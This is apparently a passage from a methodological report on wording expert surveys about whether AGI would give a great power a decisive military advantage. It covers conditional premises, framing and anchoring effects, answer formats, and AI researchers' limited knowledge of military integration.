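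Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to suppose that in a future trial, 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. The median forecast probability of a large outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. This premise leaves respondents less to infer because it specifies what people achieved with the AI rather than how the AI did on an exam. A military version might be "In a large field exercise, brigades with AI planners beat equally equipped brigades without them four times out of five." Respondents would still have to judge whether this result would carry over to a real war, and their answers would provide no information about submarines or missile defense.

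### Premises based on a military quantity

Pruet and colleagues use the example of a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing. A submarine officer can reason about the consequences of that speed-up without having any opinion about AGI. The paper avoids predicting when AI will reach particular capabilities or what its final capabilities will be.

AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such materials could make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea, and these might detect a submarine's metal hull. However, Pruet and colleagues say that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

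This premise leaves out research into hiding submarines. If AI speeds up science in general, navies might also get quieter submarines and better decoys ten times as fast. A respondent who assumes that only sensing improves will probably be much more worried than one who assumes that hiding improves too. The premise also doesn't specify whether one country gets the sensors or all of them do.

To get from this premise to AGI, a researcher needs one more estimate. Let A be the arrival of AGI by the end of 2035, as before, let Q be the tenfold speed-up, and let M be a decisive advantage for one power by the end of 2040. Then:

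P(M | A) = P(M | A and Q) × P(Q | A) + P(M | A and not Q) × P(not Q | A)

Suppose AI researchers put the chance that AGI would bring the speed-up at 0.3. Naval experts put the chance of a decisive advantage at 0.4 if AGI brings the speed-up and 0.1 if AGI arrives without it. The chance of a decisive advantage given AGI is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.19.

The weak point is P(Q | A), the chance that AGI would produce the speed-up. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats it as an open question whether even superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) can usefully estimate how much an AI capability would help with one step of a cyberattack. Estimating AGI's effect on a whole field of military science is probably harder.

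### Facts that most premises leave open

Whatever kind of premise a researcher chooses, an answer about military power depends on several other facts.

| Fact | A version that favors a decisive advantage | A version that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the system | One government | Companies in several rival countries |
| How long the lead lasts | Five years | Three months |
| Whether rivals know | They find out too late to respond | They know from the start |
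| Cost and computing supply | Only the leader can run many copies | Rivals can run as many copies |
| Robotics and manufacturing | Factories quickly turn designs into weapons | New weapons take ten years to build |
| Reliability | It works in combat as well as in tests | It fails in unfamiliar conditions |
| Military integration | Units have trained with it for years | It has never left the laboratory |

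The length of the lead matters because the case for racing assumes an enduring advantage, as Frelinger and Mueller note. Most armed forces would need more than three months just to sign a contract, so a three-month lead would end before they could use it.

Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that would make the computing supply easier to specify. These are how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce continuously, and how long its government would need to redirect that computing power to national purposes in an emergency. A country with more computing power but no quick way to redirect it might be worse off in a crisis than a rival that has less but can redirect it faster.

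A premise in which rivals know nothing about a country's AI progress could make both a decisive advantage and war more likely. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make major discoveries inside a data center that outsiders can barely observe. If so, a rival might not know that it needed new defenses. But a government that can't see what its rival is doing may also fear the worst and attack early.

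Experts can appear to disagree about the effects of AGI when they only differ on whether the term includes robotics. In one document, the AI research organization METR uses the term for AI that can do almost any expert job, even a project lasting months, except physical labor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* calls systems that could replace much of the work people do at a computer "weaker" forms of AGI. Its "strong" AGI includes superhuman robots that could, for example, assemble a car.

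Suppose a naval planner and an AI engineer are asked, "If AGI exists by 2035, how likely is it that one great power gains a decisive military advantage by 2040?" Both think the chance would be 10 percent if AGI could work only through computers, because shipyards and missile factories would remain slow, and 60 percent if AGI came with capable robots. Although they hold the same beliefs, the planner answers 10 percent and the engineer answers 60 percent, because the planner assumes there are no such robots and the engineer assumes there are.

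The planner and the engineer differ only in how they interpreted the question, but a reader would see a 50-point gap between defense and AI expertise. The gap disappears if the researcher asks each of them both versions of the question.

A careful respondent could also answer the vague question by weighting each possibility by its probability. If the planner thought there was a 30 percent chance that AGI would come with capable robots, the answer would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 percent. That is a legitimate conditional judgment, and a vague premise would be fine if everyone reasoned this way. But doing this for all seven facts would take a lot of work, and it is easier to imagine one kind of AGI and answer for that.

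### "Without major negative disruption"

Some surveys of AI timelines include a condition that causes problems for military research. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

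This request is sensible for AI researchers because they know about AI progress but have no special knowledge of the chance of a pandemic or a world war. The proviso lets them leave such events out. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047.

A similar question, about when machines could take over every occupation, didn't include the proviso, and its 50 percent date was 2116. Grace and colleagues mention expected disruption as one possible reason for the gap, but the two questions also differed in other ways. Disruption alone seems unlikely to explain a difference of 69 years, since respondents would have to expect extremely damaging or long-lasting setbacks.

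A forecast with the proviso is itself a conditional judgment, so it can't be used directly as P(A), the overall probability of AGI. Suppose an expert gives AGI by 2035 a 50 percent chance without a major disruption and a 10 percent chance with one, and thinks a disruption has a 20 percent chance of occurring. Then:

P(A) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42

The proviso would do more harm in a question about war. A war between the United States and China before AGI arrived could destroy data centers or cut off the supply of advanced chips, and most people would call that a major disruption. Such a war might even be about AGI. CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported this as a proposal to consider striking Chinese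 data centers.

Pruet and colleagues explain that if AI improves gently with more resources, a country that is behind has little reason to go to war over it. But if a small lead could suddenly become a decisive advantage, the weaker country may prefer to attack before that happens. The proviso therefore excludes some of the wars most closely connected to AGI, in the worlds where AGI matters most. A military survey that copied the proviso could make the approach to AGI look safer than its respondents think it is.

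It also isn't clear when the proviso ends. If it applies until 2040, respondents can't consider a war in 2038 caused by AGI that arrived in 2035, but they can if it applies only until AGI arrives. The simplest solution is to leave the proviso out of questions about war, use it only when asking AI researchers about technical progress, and ask separately about the chance and effect of a disruption.

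### The cost of adding detail

Since vague premises cause so much trouble, it is tempting to specify everything. But each condition makes the premise less likely, unless the condition was certain anyway. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which each probability assumes that the conditions above it are true:

| Condition | Probability | Probability of the whole premise so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
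| AGI exists by the end of 2035 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only one country has it | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Its closest rival is at least two years behind | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Its armed forces have already trained with it | 0.3 | 0.036 |
| Capable robots are cheap and plentiful | 0.3 | 0.011 |

An expert may put the chance of a decisive advantage in this world at 80 percent. But this world has only about a 1 percent chance of occurring, so it adds less than one percentage point to the expert's overall forecast of a decisive advantage. A headline that gave only the 80 percent figure would be very misleading.

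Covering all the alternatives quickly becomes impractical as conditions are added. The *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* uses three either-or conditions to sort the future into eight worlds. Seven such conditions, one for each fact in the earlier table, would produce 128. A few broad scenarios, such as slow and rapid AI progress, are easier to manage, but each combines many conditions.

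A researcher can choose which details to include by running a small pilot and noting what respondents ask. In the malware workshop run by Murray and colleagues, the experts wanted to know how good the target's defenses were, how skilled the average criminal group was at using language models, and how long the group had. The researcher can then change one fact at a time. The premise has to state the length of the lead if increasing it from three months to three years raises the median answer from 10 to 50 percent, but it can leave out the system's cost if halving that cost changes the answer by 2 percentage points.

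A premise should leave some facts open, even very important ones. Suppose it says that by 2038 the US Navy has installed the new sensors on every ship and trained its crews. The answers will be easier to compare, but the researcher will have decided for defense experts the question they know most about. A premise should usually specify the starting situation and let respondents judge what happens next.

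### Rewriting a vague question

The original question was:

> If AGI exists, how likely is it that one great power gains a decisive military advantage within five years?

A first rewrite makes the capability and the outcome clearer:

> Suppose that by the end of 2035, an AI system exists that can do the vast majority of expert work that doesn't require a body, including projects that take months. How likely is it that by the end of 2040, one great power could destroy enough of another's nuclear forces to escape serious retaliation?

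The premise now describes the system instead of calling it AGI, so it no longer matters whether respondents think the term is hype or that AGI already exists. The question names a particular ability instead of "decisive military advantage", because one respondent might have taken that phrase to mean a nuclear first strike and another an easy victory in a conventional war. The researcher now needs a separate question about conventional war. Calendar dates replace "within five years" so that the answers fit the identity, although the choice of dates can influence the answers.

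The second rewrite fixes the starting situation:

> It is the end of 2035. One American company has an AI system that can do the vast majority of expert work that doesn't require a body, including projects that take months. The best Chinese system is about two years behind, and China's government knows this. The US armed forces have used the company's earlier systems but not this one. Robots and weapons factories are about as good as you would have expected without this system. Anything could happen after this, including theft of the system or a war to stop its use. How likely is it that the United States could destroy enough of China's nuclear forces to escape serious retaliation by the end of 2040?

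This version specifies who has the system, how far behind the rival is, and what the rival knows. It states the size of the lead in 2035 but leaves open whether the United States is still ahead in 2037, because assuming a continued lead would rule out theft. Theft is a realistic possibility, since CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

The sentence about the armed forces specifies how much integration has happened by 2035 but lets respondents judge how much more would happen by 2040. The sentence about robots prevents the misunderstanding between the planner and the engineer, while allowing the AI to improve robots later. The sentence about theft and war does the opposite of the no-disruption proviso.

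The question still leaves out reliability and how many copies the company can run, and a pilot would show whether either needs to be added. It also covers only a world in which the United States leads, so it needs a matching version with China ahead. The researcher shouldn't use the answer as P(M | A), because AGI could arrive in many ways the question doesn't describe. The first rewrite is better for forecasting this outcome overall, and the second for finding out whether experts still disagree when they picture the same world.

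## Effects of wording, answer format and stated dates

Two respondents with the same beliefs and the same premise may give different answers if their questions differ in wording or answer format. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by different wordings of what is meant to be the same question. Some of the best evidence on framing effects in AI forecasts comes from the October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, because Grace and colleagues built several wording experiments into it.

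The survey's forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. When it was run, the expected date for machines to outperform people at every task was already 13 years earlier than in a similar survey fourteen months before. The wording effects have been more stable than the forecasts, and the two largest appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### Tasks and occupations

The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task by 2047, and of machines that can do every occupation by 2116. The order of these dates seems wrong, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

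The survey randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so nobody had to notice the conflict. The question about tasks was answered by 1,714 people and the one about occupations by 774. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group contained many more skeptics, so a gap as large as 69 years must come mainly from the questions.

The gap was much smaller for early dates. The forecasts gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 for all tasks and by 2037 for all occupations.

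Besides the proviso about disruption, the two questions had different lead-ins. People in the occupations group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may also think of occupations as including more physical work, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions to consider only what was feasible.

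The experiment can't separate these explanations because the questions differed in several ways. Researchers could test the effect of the lead-in by having a random half of the occupations group skip it. Until someone does, researchers shouldn't compare dates from a defense survey that asks about replacing pilots and infantry sergeants before asking about AGI with dates from one that starts with AGI.

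### Asking for a year or for a probability

The same survey also tested two answer formats. Half of the participants, chosen at random, said how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible in a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The question about all tasks used 40 instead of 50 because an earlier survey had done so by mistake, and the researchers kept it for consistency.

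The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average reached 50 percent.

| Question | Answer format | Years from 2023 | Calendar year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | Years for given probabilities | 17 | 2040 |
| All tasks | Probabilities for given years | 34 | 2057 |
| All tasks | Both combined | 24 | 2047 |
| All occupations | Both combined | 93 | 2116 |

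Asking for probabilities rather than years doubled the estimated time to a 50 percent chance. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave them equal weight. Their headline date would have been 2057 if they had used only the probability format, or 2040 if they had used only the other.

It isn't clear why the formats produce different answers. The years listed in the question may suggest that it's reasonable to expect a wait of decades. People may also be reluctant to write a high probability for something so dramatic. For example, someone might answer 10 percent within 10 years, 25 percent within 20 and 45 percent within 40, which puts the 50 percent date after 2063. Asked directly for a 50 percent date, the same person might have written 2045.

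The answer format affects P(A), the probability of AGI by the end of 2035. IST asked security practitioners for the years that matched given probabilities. If the pattern in the AI survey holds for them, a P(A) calculated from those years will tend to be higher than one they would have given directly. A researcher who uses one format for defense experts and the other for AI researchers could easily mistake this effect for a disagreement about timelines. It is better to use the same format for both groups, or to assign the two formats at random within each group and report the results for each format separately.

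Some participants in the AI survey wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, when asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues corrected these answers by subtracting 2023. They also recorded answers such as "never" and "infinity" as 100 million years, which kept those participants in the results. A defense survey could do the same for experts who think AGI will never arrive.

### A narrower risk with a higher estimate

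The AI researchers also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each saw one of three wordings, chosen at random.

| Cause and period in the question | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

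Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for the narrower risk was twice as high. Naming a specific cause may have reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked, as with the Soviet invasion in Tversky and Kahneman's Istanbul experiment.

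Some changes in wording have little effect. When the researchers asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example about biased AI, and their answers were almost the same as those of the other half.

### Why 2032 and 2050 are not a disagreement

In spring 2026, two surveys produced very different dates for AGI. The median best guess in IST's survey of security practitioners was 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for AI experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because the two surveys asked about different things, the 18-year gap between the medians for security practitioners and AI experts does not show that practitioners expect AGI 18 years sooner.

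| | IST | Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required ability | "Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains" | Outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Availability | Not specified | Commercially available |
| Running cost | Not specified | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labor |
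| Test of arrival | AGI-like systems emerge | More than half of FRI's panelists agree that AGI exists |
| Respondents | 111 US-based security practitioners, recruited through networks | A standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters |
| Format | Years for a 10, 50 and 90% chance | Chance of AGI before 2100, then the year if it happens |
| Survey dates | April 30 to July 15, 2026 | April 20 to May 11, 2026 |

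Most of the differences in definition probably make FRI's date later. A system as good as an average lawyer or engineer might meet IST's definition but not FRI's. A secret military system could also meet IST's definition, but it wouldn't meet FRI's, which requires a commercial product. This matters for a study of military power because a government might use such a system for years before anyone could buy it. A footnote in FRI's post gives a different definition, which refers to top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

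FRI's test adds another delay because it counts AGI as having arrived only when most of the panel agrees that it has. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most of the panel won't agree until 2044 should answer 2044. A forum post, *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, makes the related complaint that another question to the same panel asked what share of panelists would choose a scenario instead of how likely the scenario was.

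FRI's 2050 is also a conditional date. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. For an expert who gave exactly these answers:

Chance by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20

Chance by 2050: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, this expert's overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. The median 90th-percentile date in IST's survey was 2040, so allowing for the condition widens the apparent gap between the two surveys.

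The samples differ in more than profession. IST's respondents were probably unusually interested in AI, and some answered after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. FRI's survey had closed a month before the release.

Whether security practitioners appear to agree with forecasters depends on which forecast they are compared with. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, citing a model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and a Metaculus question about the first "weakly general" AI. A comparison with FRI's panel would have shown a gap of at least 15 years.

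FRI's experts may also expect AI to have large effects before it reaches FRI's milestone, even if they give that milestone a late date. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to that of a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. That is higher than the 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 calculated above, although one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. Some experts apparently think AI could transform society without meeting every part of FRI's definition, in which case it could presumably transform warfare too.

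A researcher could test whether the groups really disagree by randomly giving half of each group IST's definition and the other half FRI's, with the same answer format for everyone. If security practitioners' median moved from 2032 to 2045 under FRI's definition, most of the apparent disagreement would be about what counts as AGI.

### Percentages and "1 in X" odds

An earlier FRI project found a much larger effect. In a public survey that accompanied its forecasting tournament on existential risks, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events and gave their answers as "1 in X" odds. Their median estimate was 1 in 15 million.

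The second estimate was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than the first estimate of 5 percent. Grace and colleagues report that estimates of existential risk from AI also differed by a factor of almost a million.

The format and the examples changed at the same time. In a discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one commenter suggested that people who see percentages stay between 1 and 99. Someone who wants to say "extremely unlikely" may write 1 percent because 0.00001 percent looks strange. In the odds format, 1 in a million is as easy to write as 1 in 100. But the examples may also have taught people how small a small risk can be, or suggested what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Separating these effects would require randomly assigning people to four groups, so that each format is tested with and without examples.

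An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had probably surprised everyone involved. The effect shows that most members of the public don't have a stable number in mind for such risks, but not that 1 in 15 million is their true belief and 5 percent a mistake.

This study didn't test defense experts, and Grace and colleagues think that subject knowledge and quantitative training may make AI researchers less susceptible. But a skeptical planner could have the same difficulty with P(A). Suppose the planner writes 1 percent in a percentage box but would have written "1 in 10,000" as odds. If P(M | A) is 0.6, the branch of the forecast with AGI is:

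Percentage: 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006

Odds: 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006

If P(M | not A) is 0.05, this difference hardly affects the planner's overall forecast of a decisive advantage, which is between 5 and 6 percent either way. But for an outcome that only AGI could cause, the overall forecast would fall by a factor of 100. A researcher who gets an answer of 1 percent or less should therefore ask for it again as odds and, if the two answers differ, have the respondent choose between them. Conditional judgments closer to 50 percent are probably less sensitive to this problem, since percentages are precise enough in that range.

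### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's answers to move toward a number or date shown in the question. Tversky and Kahneman described the classic experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 being spun, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. The wheel obviously provided no information about the United Nations, and paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

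No published experiment seems to have done the same with AGI, by showing people different dates at random and measuring the effect on their forecasts. The closest evidence is the comparison of answer formats in the AI survey. The stated years may have acted as anchors for the people who gave probabilities, but those people were also doing a different task from the other group. A better test would ask everyone for probabilities and vary the years, with some people seeing 5, 10 and 20 years and others seeing 20, 40 and 80. The researchers could then compare the dates by which each group gave AGI a 50 percent chance.

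Examples in the instructions could have the same effect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues explain their percentile format with a sample answer of 2028, 2032 and 2050. The middle year, 2032, is also the survey's median best guess for AGI. This may be a coincidence, and readers can't tell whether respondents saw the example. A survey can avoid this problem by explaining percentiles with something unrelated, such as the height of a building.

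### When a date is useful information

A date in a premise can also change answers for good reasons. If AGI arrives in 2028, armed forces will have had little time to train with earlier systems, connect their data or buy robots, whereas they may have had nearly twenty years if it arrives in 2045. A planner who gives the same answer for both dates may not have thought about military integration.

An early date for AGI, such as 2028, could raise or lower planners' estimates of the chance of a decisive military advantage. An unprepared military would find it harder to turn AGI into an advantage, which makes a decisive one less likely. But its rivals would also be unprepared to defend themselves, which makes one more likely. Two planners could reasonably move their estimates in opposite directions, and averaging those estimates would hide the effect of the date.

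Sometimes the stated date of AGI matters only because the question has a fixed deadline. If the question asks about a decisive advantage by 2050, AGI in 2028 leaves 22 years to gain one, while AGI in 2045 leaves five. To compare the dates fairly, the researcher should ask about the same number of years after AGI arrives in each case.

Respondents may also read "AGI arrives in 2028" in a survey from a well-known institute and assume that its experts expect AGI around then. That is reasonable unless they are told otherwise, but it should affect when they expect AGI, not their judgment of its military effects if it did arrive in 2028. The researcher can reduce the problem by explaining that a computer chose the date at random.

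### A test with randomized dates

An experiment could separate the effect of the information a stated date conveys from its anchoring effect. Researchers would randomly assign respondents to five groups and give all of them the same definitions of AGI and decisive advantage. Every group would answer the same question: "How likely is it that one great power gains a decisive military advantage within five years of AGI's arrival?"

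| Group | What respondents see before the question |
| --- | --- |
| Stated 2028 | "Suppose AGI arrives in January 2028." |
| Stated 2045 | "Suppose AGI arrives in January 2045." |
| Years from arrival | "Suppose AGI arrives. Call that moment the start of Year 1." |
| Irrelevant 2028 | The number 2028 from a random draw, then the "Year 1" premise |
| Irrelevant 2045 | The number 2045 from a random draw, then the "Year 1" premise |

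In the last two groups, the computer draws one of the two numbers, and respondents read that the number has nothing to do with AGI. They type the number into a box so that they notice it.

Suppose the average answers, which are invented here, are as follows:

| Group | Average probability |
| --- | --- |
| Stated 2028 | 30% |
| Stated 2045 | 42% |
| Years from arrival | 33% |
| Irrelevant 2028 | 32% |
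| Irrelevant 2045 | 35% |

Changing the date stated in the premise shifts answers by 12 points in total. Changing an irrelevant date shifts them by 3 points, which measures anchoring, since respondents know that these dates are unrelated to AGI. The other 9 points are a rough estimate of how much respondents used the stated date as information.

This estimate may be too high, because a date could anchor people more strongly when they have to reason from it than when they have only typed it into a box. The researcher can check by repeating the two stated-date groups with a premise that also specifies how much the armed forces have prepared, how good robots are and how far behind the closest rival is. If the 12-point gap shrinks to about 3, respondents were mostly using the date to infer these facts. If it stays near 12, they were either inferring something else from the date or anchoring on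 it more strongly than the random draw suggested.

The group whose question counted years from AGI's arrival, without stating a date, gave an average answer of 33 percent. This is closer to the average for 2028 than to the one for 2045, so many respondents may have assumed that AGI would arrive soon. The researcher could check this against the group's timeline beliefs, which were collected before the experiment. If people who expect AGI by 2030 answer about 30 percent and people who expect it in the 2040s answer about 42 percent, respondents are filling in their own dates, and leaving out the date brings timeline beliefs back into the conditional judgment.

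Seeing a year may have little effect on people's answers when they are giving a percentage, but more when they are giving another year. The test should therefore end by asking everyone when AGI will have a 50 percent chance of existing. If the group shown 2045 as an irrelevant number gives later dates than the group shown 2028, ordinary numbers on a questionnaire can shift timeline beliefs. A similar gap between the two stated-date groups would be another reason to record timeline beliefs first.

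The main obstacle is the number of respondents. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about 25 points, the researcher needs roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 1,100 to detect a 3-point difference. Dividing IST's 111 respondents into five groups would put about 22 in each, enough to reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points. The AI survey's 2,778 participants, divided the same way, would also be too few to reliably detect the 3-point anchoring effect in the example.

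With a small group of defense experts, it makes more sense to ask each person about both dates, in random order, and then ask why the answers differ. A planner might explain that armed forces could retrain and replace much of their equipment by 2045 but not by 2028, which would be a good reason for a 12-point difference. If the planner can't give a reason, the interviewer can ask for both answers again. This method measures anchoring less clearly, because the second answer may be anchored to the first. But it can show how experts think preparation time would change AGI's military effects.

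## Asking AI researchers about military integration

Clear wording doesn't help a respondent who lacks the knowledge to answer. An AI researcher may accept the premise that AGI exists by the end of 2035, picture the intended system, and still not know how long an army would take to put it to use. That depends on military integration, the work of turning a technology into a capability that forces can use in the field.

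Richard Danzig remarked in 2026 that AI's military impact depends mostly on assimilation, and many others share this view. The national security leaders whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often called adoption the decisive factor. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, argues that social, organizational, cultural and doctrinal factors will help determine how far AI disrupts the balance of power. If this view is right, a survey of AI researchers about military power mostly tests their knowledge of a subject outside their field.

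### What the question assumes they know

To estimate the chance that AGI gives one great power a decisive advantage within five years, a respondent needs some view of the following:

- Procurement. Someone has to request the money, choose a supplier and sign a contract before any unit receives anything. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* recommends simpler procurement as one remedy for the US government's slow adoption of AI.
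- Testing. A company can release a chatbot and fix its faults as users report them. A navy wants to know beforehand what a system does when a sensor fails or an enemy feeds it false data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for a standard way to measure this in US defense.
- Data. Armed forces keep their data on separate networks at different levels of classification, often in formats that don't match. A researcher without a security clearance can't find out how serious the problem is.
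- Training. Crews have to learn when to rely on the system and when to overrule it.
- Doctrine, meaning the agreed methods by which a force fights. Factory owners at first used electricity as a direct substitute for their central source of mechanical power, and a headquarters that only swaps AGI in for some of its staff officers may also gain little.
- The opponent. A rival will copy the system, hide from it, jam it or attack the data centers it runs on.

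People who know little about armed forces can also underestimate how quickly they adopt AI. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched its own generative AI platform 54 days after the order to do so. By August 2026 the platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 percent of the defense workforce and military combined. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign. A researcher who has heard only that military procurement takes fifteen years would not have predicted either development.

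These cases don't show how fast AGI would change a war, because a clerk who summarizes documents on GenAI.mil counts as an active user, and Claude reached Central Command's targeters through an existing platform. The speed probably also varies with the kind of fighting. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at CNAS, expects the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare because AI already works in that environment and logistics don't slow it down, according to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He describes the rivalry between the United States and China as a competition over whose organizational culture can adopt AI.

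AGI could also do some of the integration work. It could convert data between formats, write test plans and tutor crews, but it couldn't vote on a budget or make generals trust it. Planners who estimate fielding times from past programs may overlook this, so they also need some of the AI researcher's knowledge.

### Answering about capability instead of effect

AI researchers' typical error is to answer a question about military effect as if it were about capability. For example, a researcher who is asked whether AGI would produce a decisive advantage considers whether AGI could find flaws in enemy networks or design a better missile, decides that it probably could, and answers 50 percent.

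Let F be the event that a great power's armed forces field AGI by the end of 2040. A and M are, as before, the arrival of AGI by the end of 2035 and a decisive advantage by the end of 2040. If a decisive advantage requires fielding, then:

P(M | A) = P(F | A) × P(M | A and F)

Suppose the chance of fielding is 0.3 and the chance of a decisive effect after fielding is 0.5:

P(M | A) = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

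A respondent who skips the fielding step says 0.5, more than three times the probability their own beliefs imply. If a defense planner with the same beliefs remembers the step and says 0.15, readers will think the two disagree by 35 percentage points about the power of AGI, although they agree.

A high answer alone doesn't prove that someone made this error. A researcher may believe that fielding is 90 percent likely and that a decisive effect would then be 55 percent likely, which also gives about 0.5.

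The evidence that AI researchers make the error is indirect. The best evidence comes from the laboratory trial described earlier, in which far fewer novices with language models succeeded than forecasters had expected, even though a model had already done as well as expert virologists on a test. This suggests that people can badly overestimate how much a capability shown on a test will help with practical work. But not all of those forecasters were AI researchers, and they may have considered the practical obstacles but underrated them.

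AI companies' safety frameworks are a looser parallel. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology for AI risk modeling that these frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting risk, and that analyses based on capability often miss how attackers behave and whom they target. But companies may use capability thresholds because capability is easier to measure, not because anyone has confused it with risk.

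An early survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked who would build advanced AI. Its write-up includes the remark that governments would presumably move quickly to turn breakthroughs of strategic interest into state-controlled projects. That is the assumption at issue, but it is only one remark, and a state project would still have work to do before fielding a system.

Some AI researchers may leave out adoption when they should include it, but others may make the opposite error. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, some respondents may have estimated adoption when asked only about feasibility.

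Large surveys of AI experts about harm can't settle the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, and they put weapons and cyberattacks among the five most likely sources of severe harm over the next five years. A rating of harm combines judgments about what AI can do, who obtains it, and how well they use it, so it doesn't show how much thought an expert gave to each factor.

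Researchers could test for the error directly with three questions. They would ask for P(M | A) first, then P(F | A), then whether a decisive advantage is possible without fielding. Someone who answers 50 percent, 30 percent and "no" has contradicted themselves, because an advantage that requires fielding can't be more likely than fielding. The share of AI researchers who contradict themselves this way would be a reasonable minimum estimate of how common the error is. It would miss people who didn't consider fielding in their first answer but think it very likely, and people who noticed the conflict and adjusted their second answer.

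### Three earlier attempts

Researchers have put military questions to AI specialists at least three times in conditional form. None of the three studies asked about fielding.

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at an AGI conference in Washington in March 2009. They described the survey first in a magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), and then in an academic paper, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). Eleven of the participants were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the rest worked at research organizations or companies. All but four were doing AI research at the time.

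The participants estimated the probability of a bad outcome for humanity in three cases, where the first AGI able to pass the Turing test (conversing well enough to be mistaken for a human) came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four put the probability above 60 percent in all three cases. Only four gave the same figure for every developer, so most thought the developer mattered, but they disagreed about which was most dangerous. Some worried mainly about AGI itself and others about the people in control of it.

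The AGI-09 survey is good evidence that AI researchers will answer a question about a military developer, but poor evidence of what would happen if the US military developed AGI. Respondents who worried about the people in control had to imagine what the military would do with AGI, and the published description doesn't indicate that any of the 21 had worked in defense. The question also assumed that the military had a working AGI, and it asked about harm to humanity, which could be high whether or not the military gained an advantage. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* adds that people at such a conference were probably unusually optimistic about AGI, and that it's unclear which version of the Turing test they had in mind.

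Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent a questionnaire to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 responses. Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred and divided the probability among five explanations and "other". One explanation was a war between humans, made worse by developments in AI, that would not have ended in catastrophe without them.

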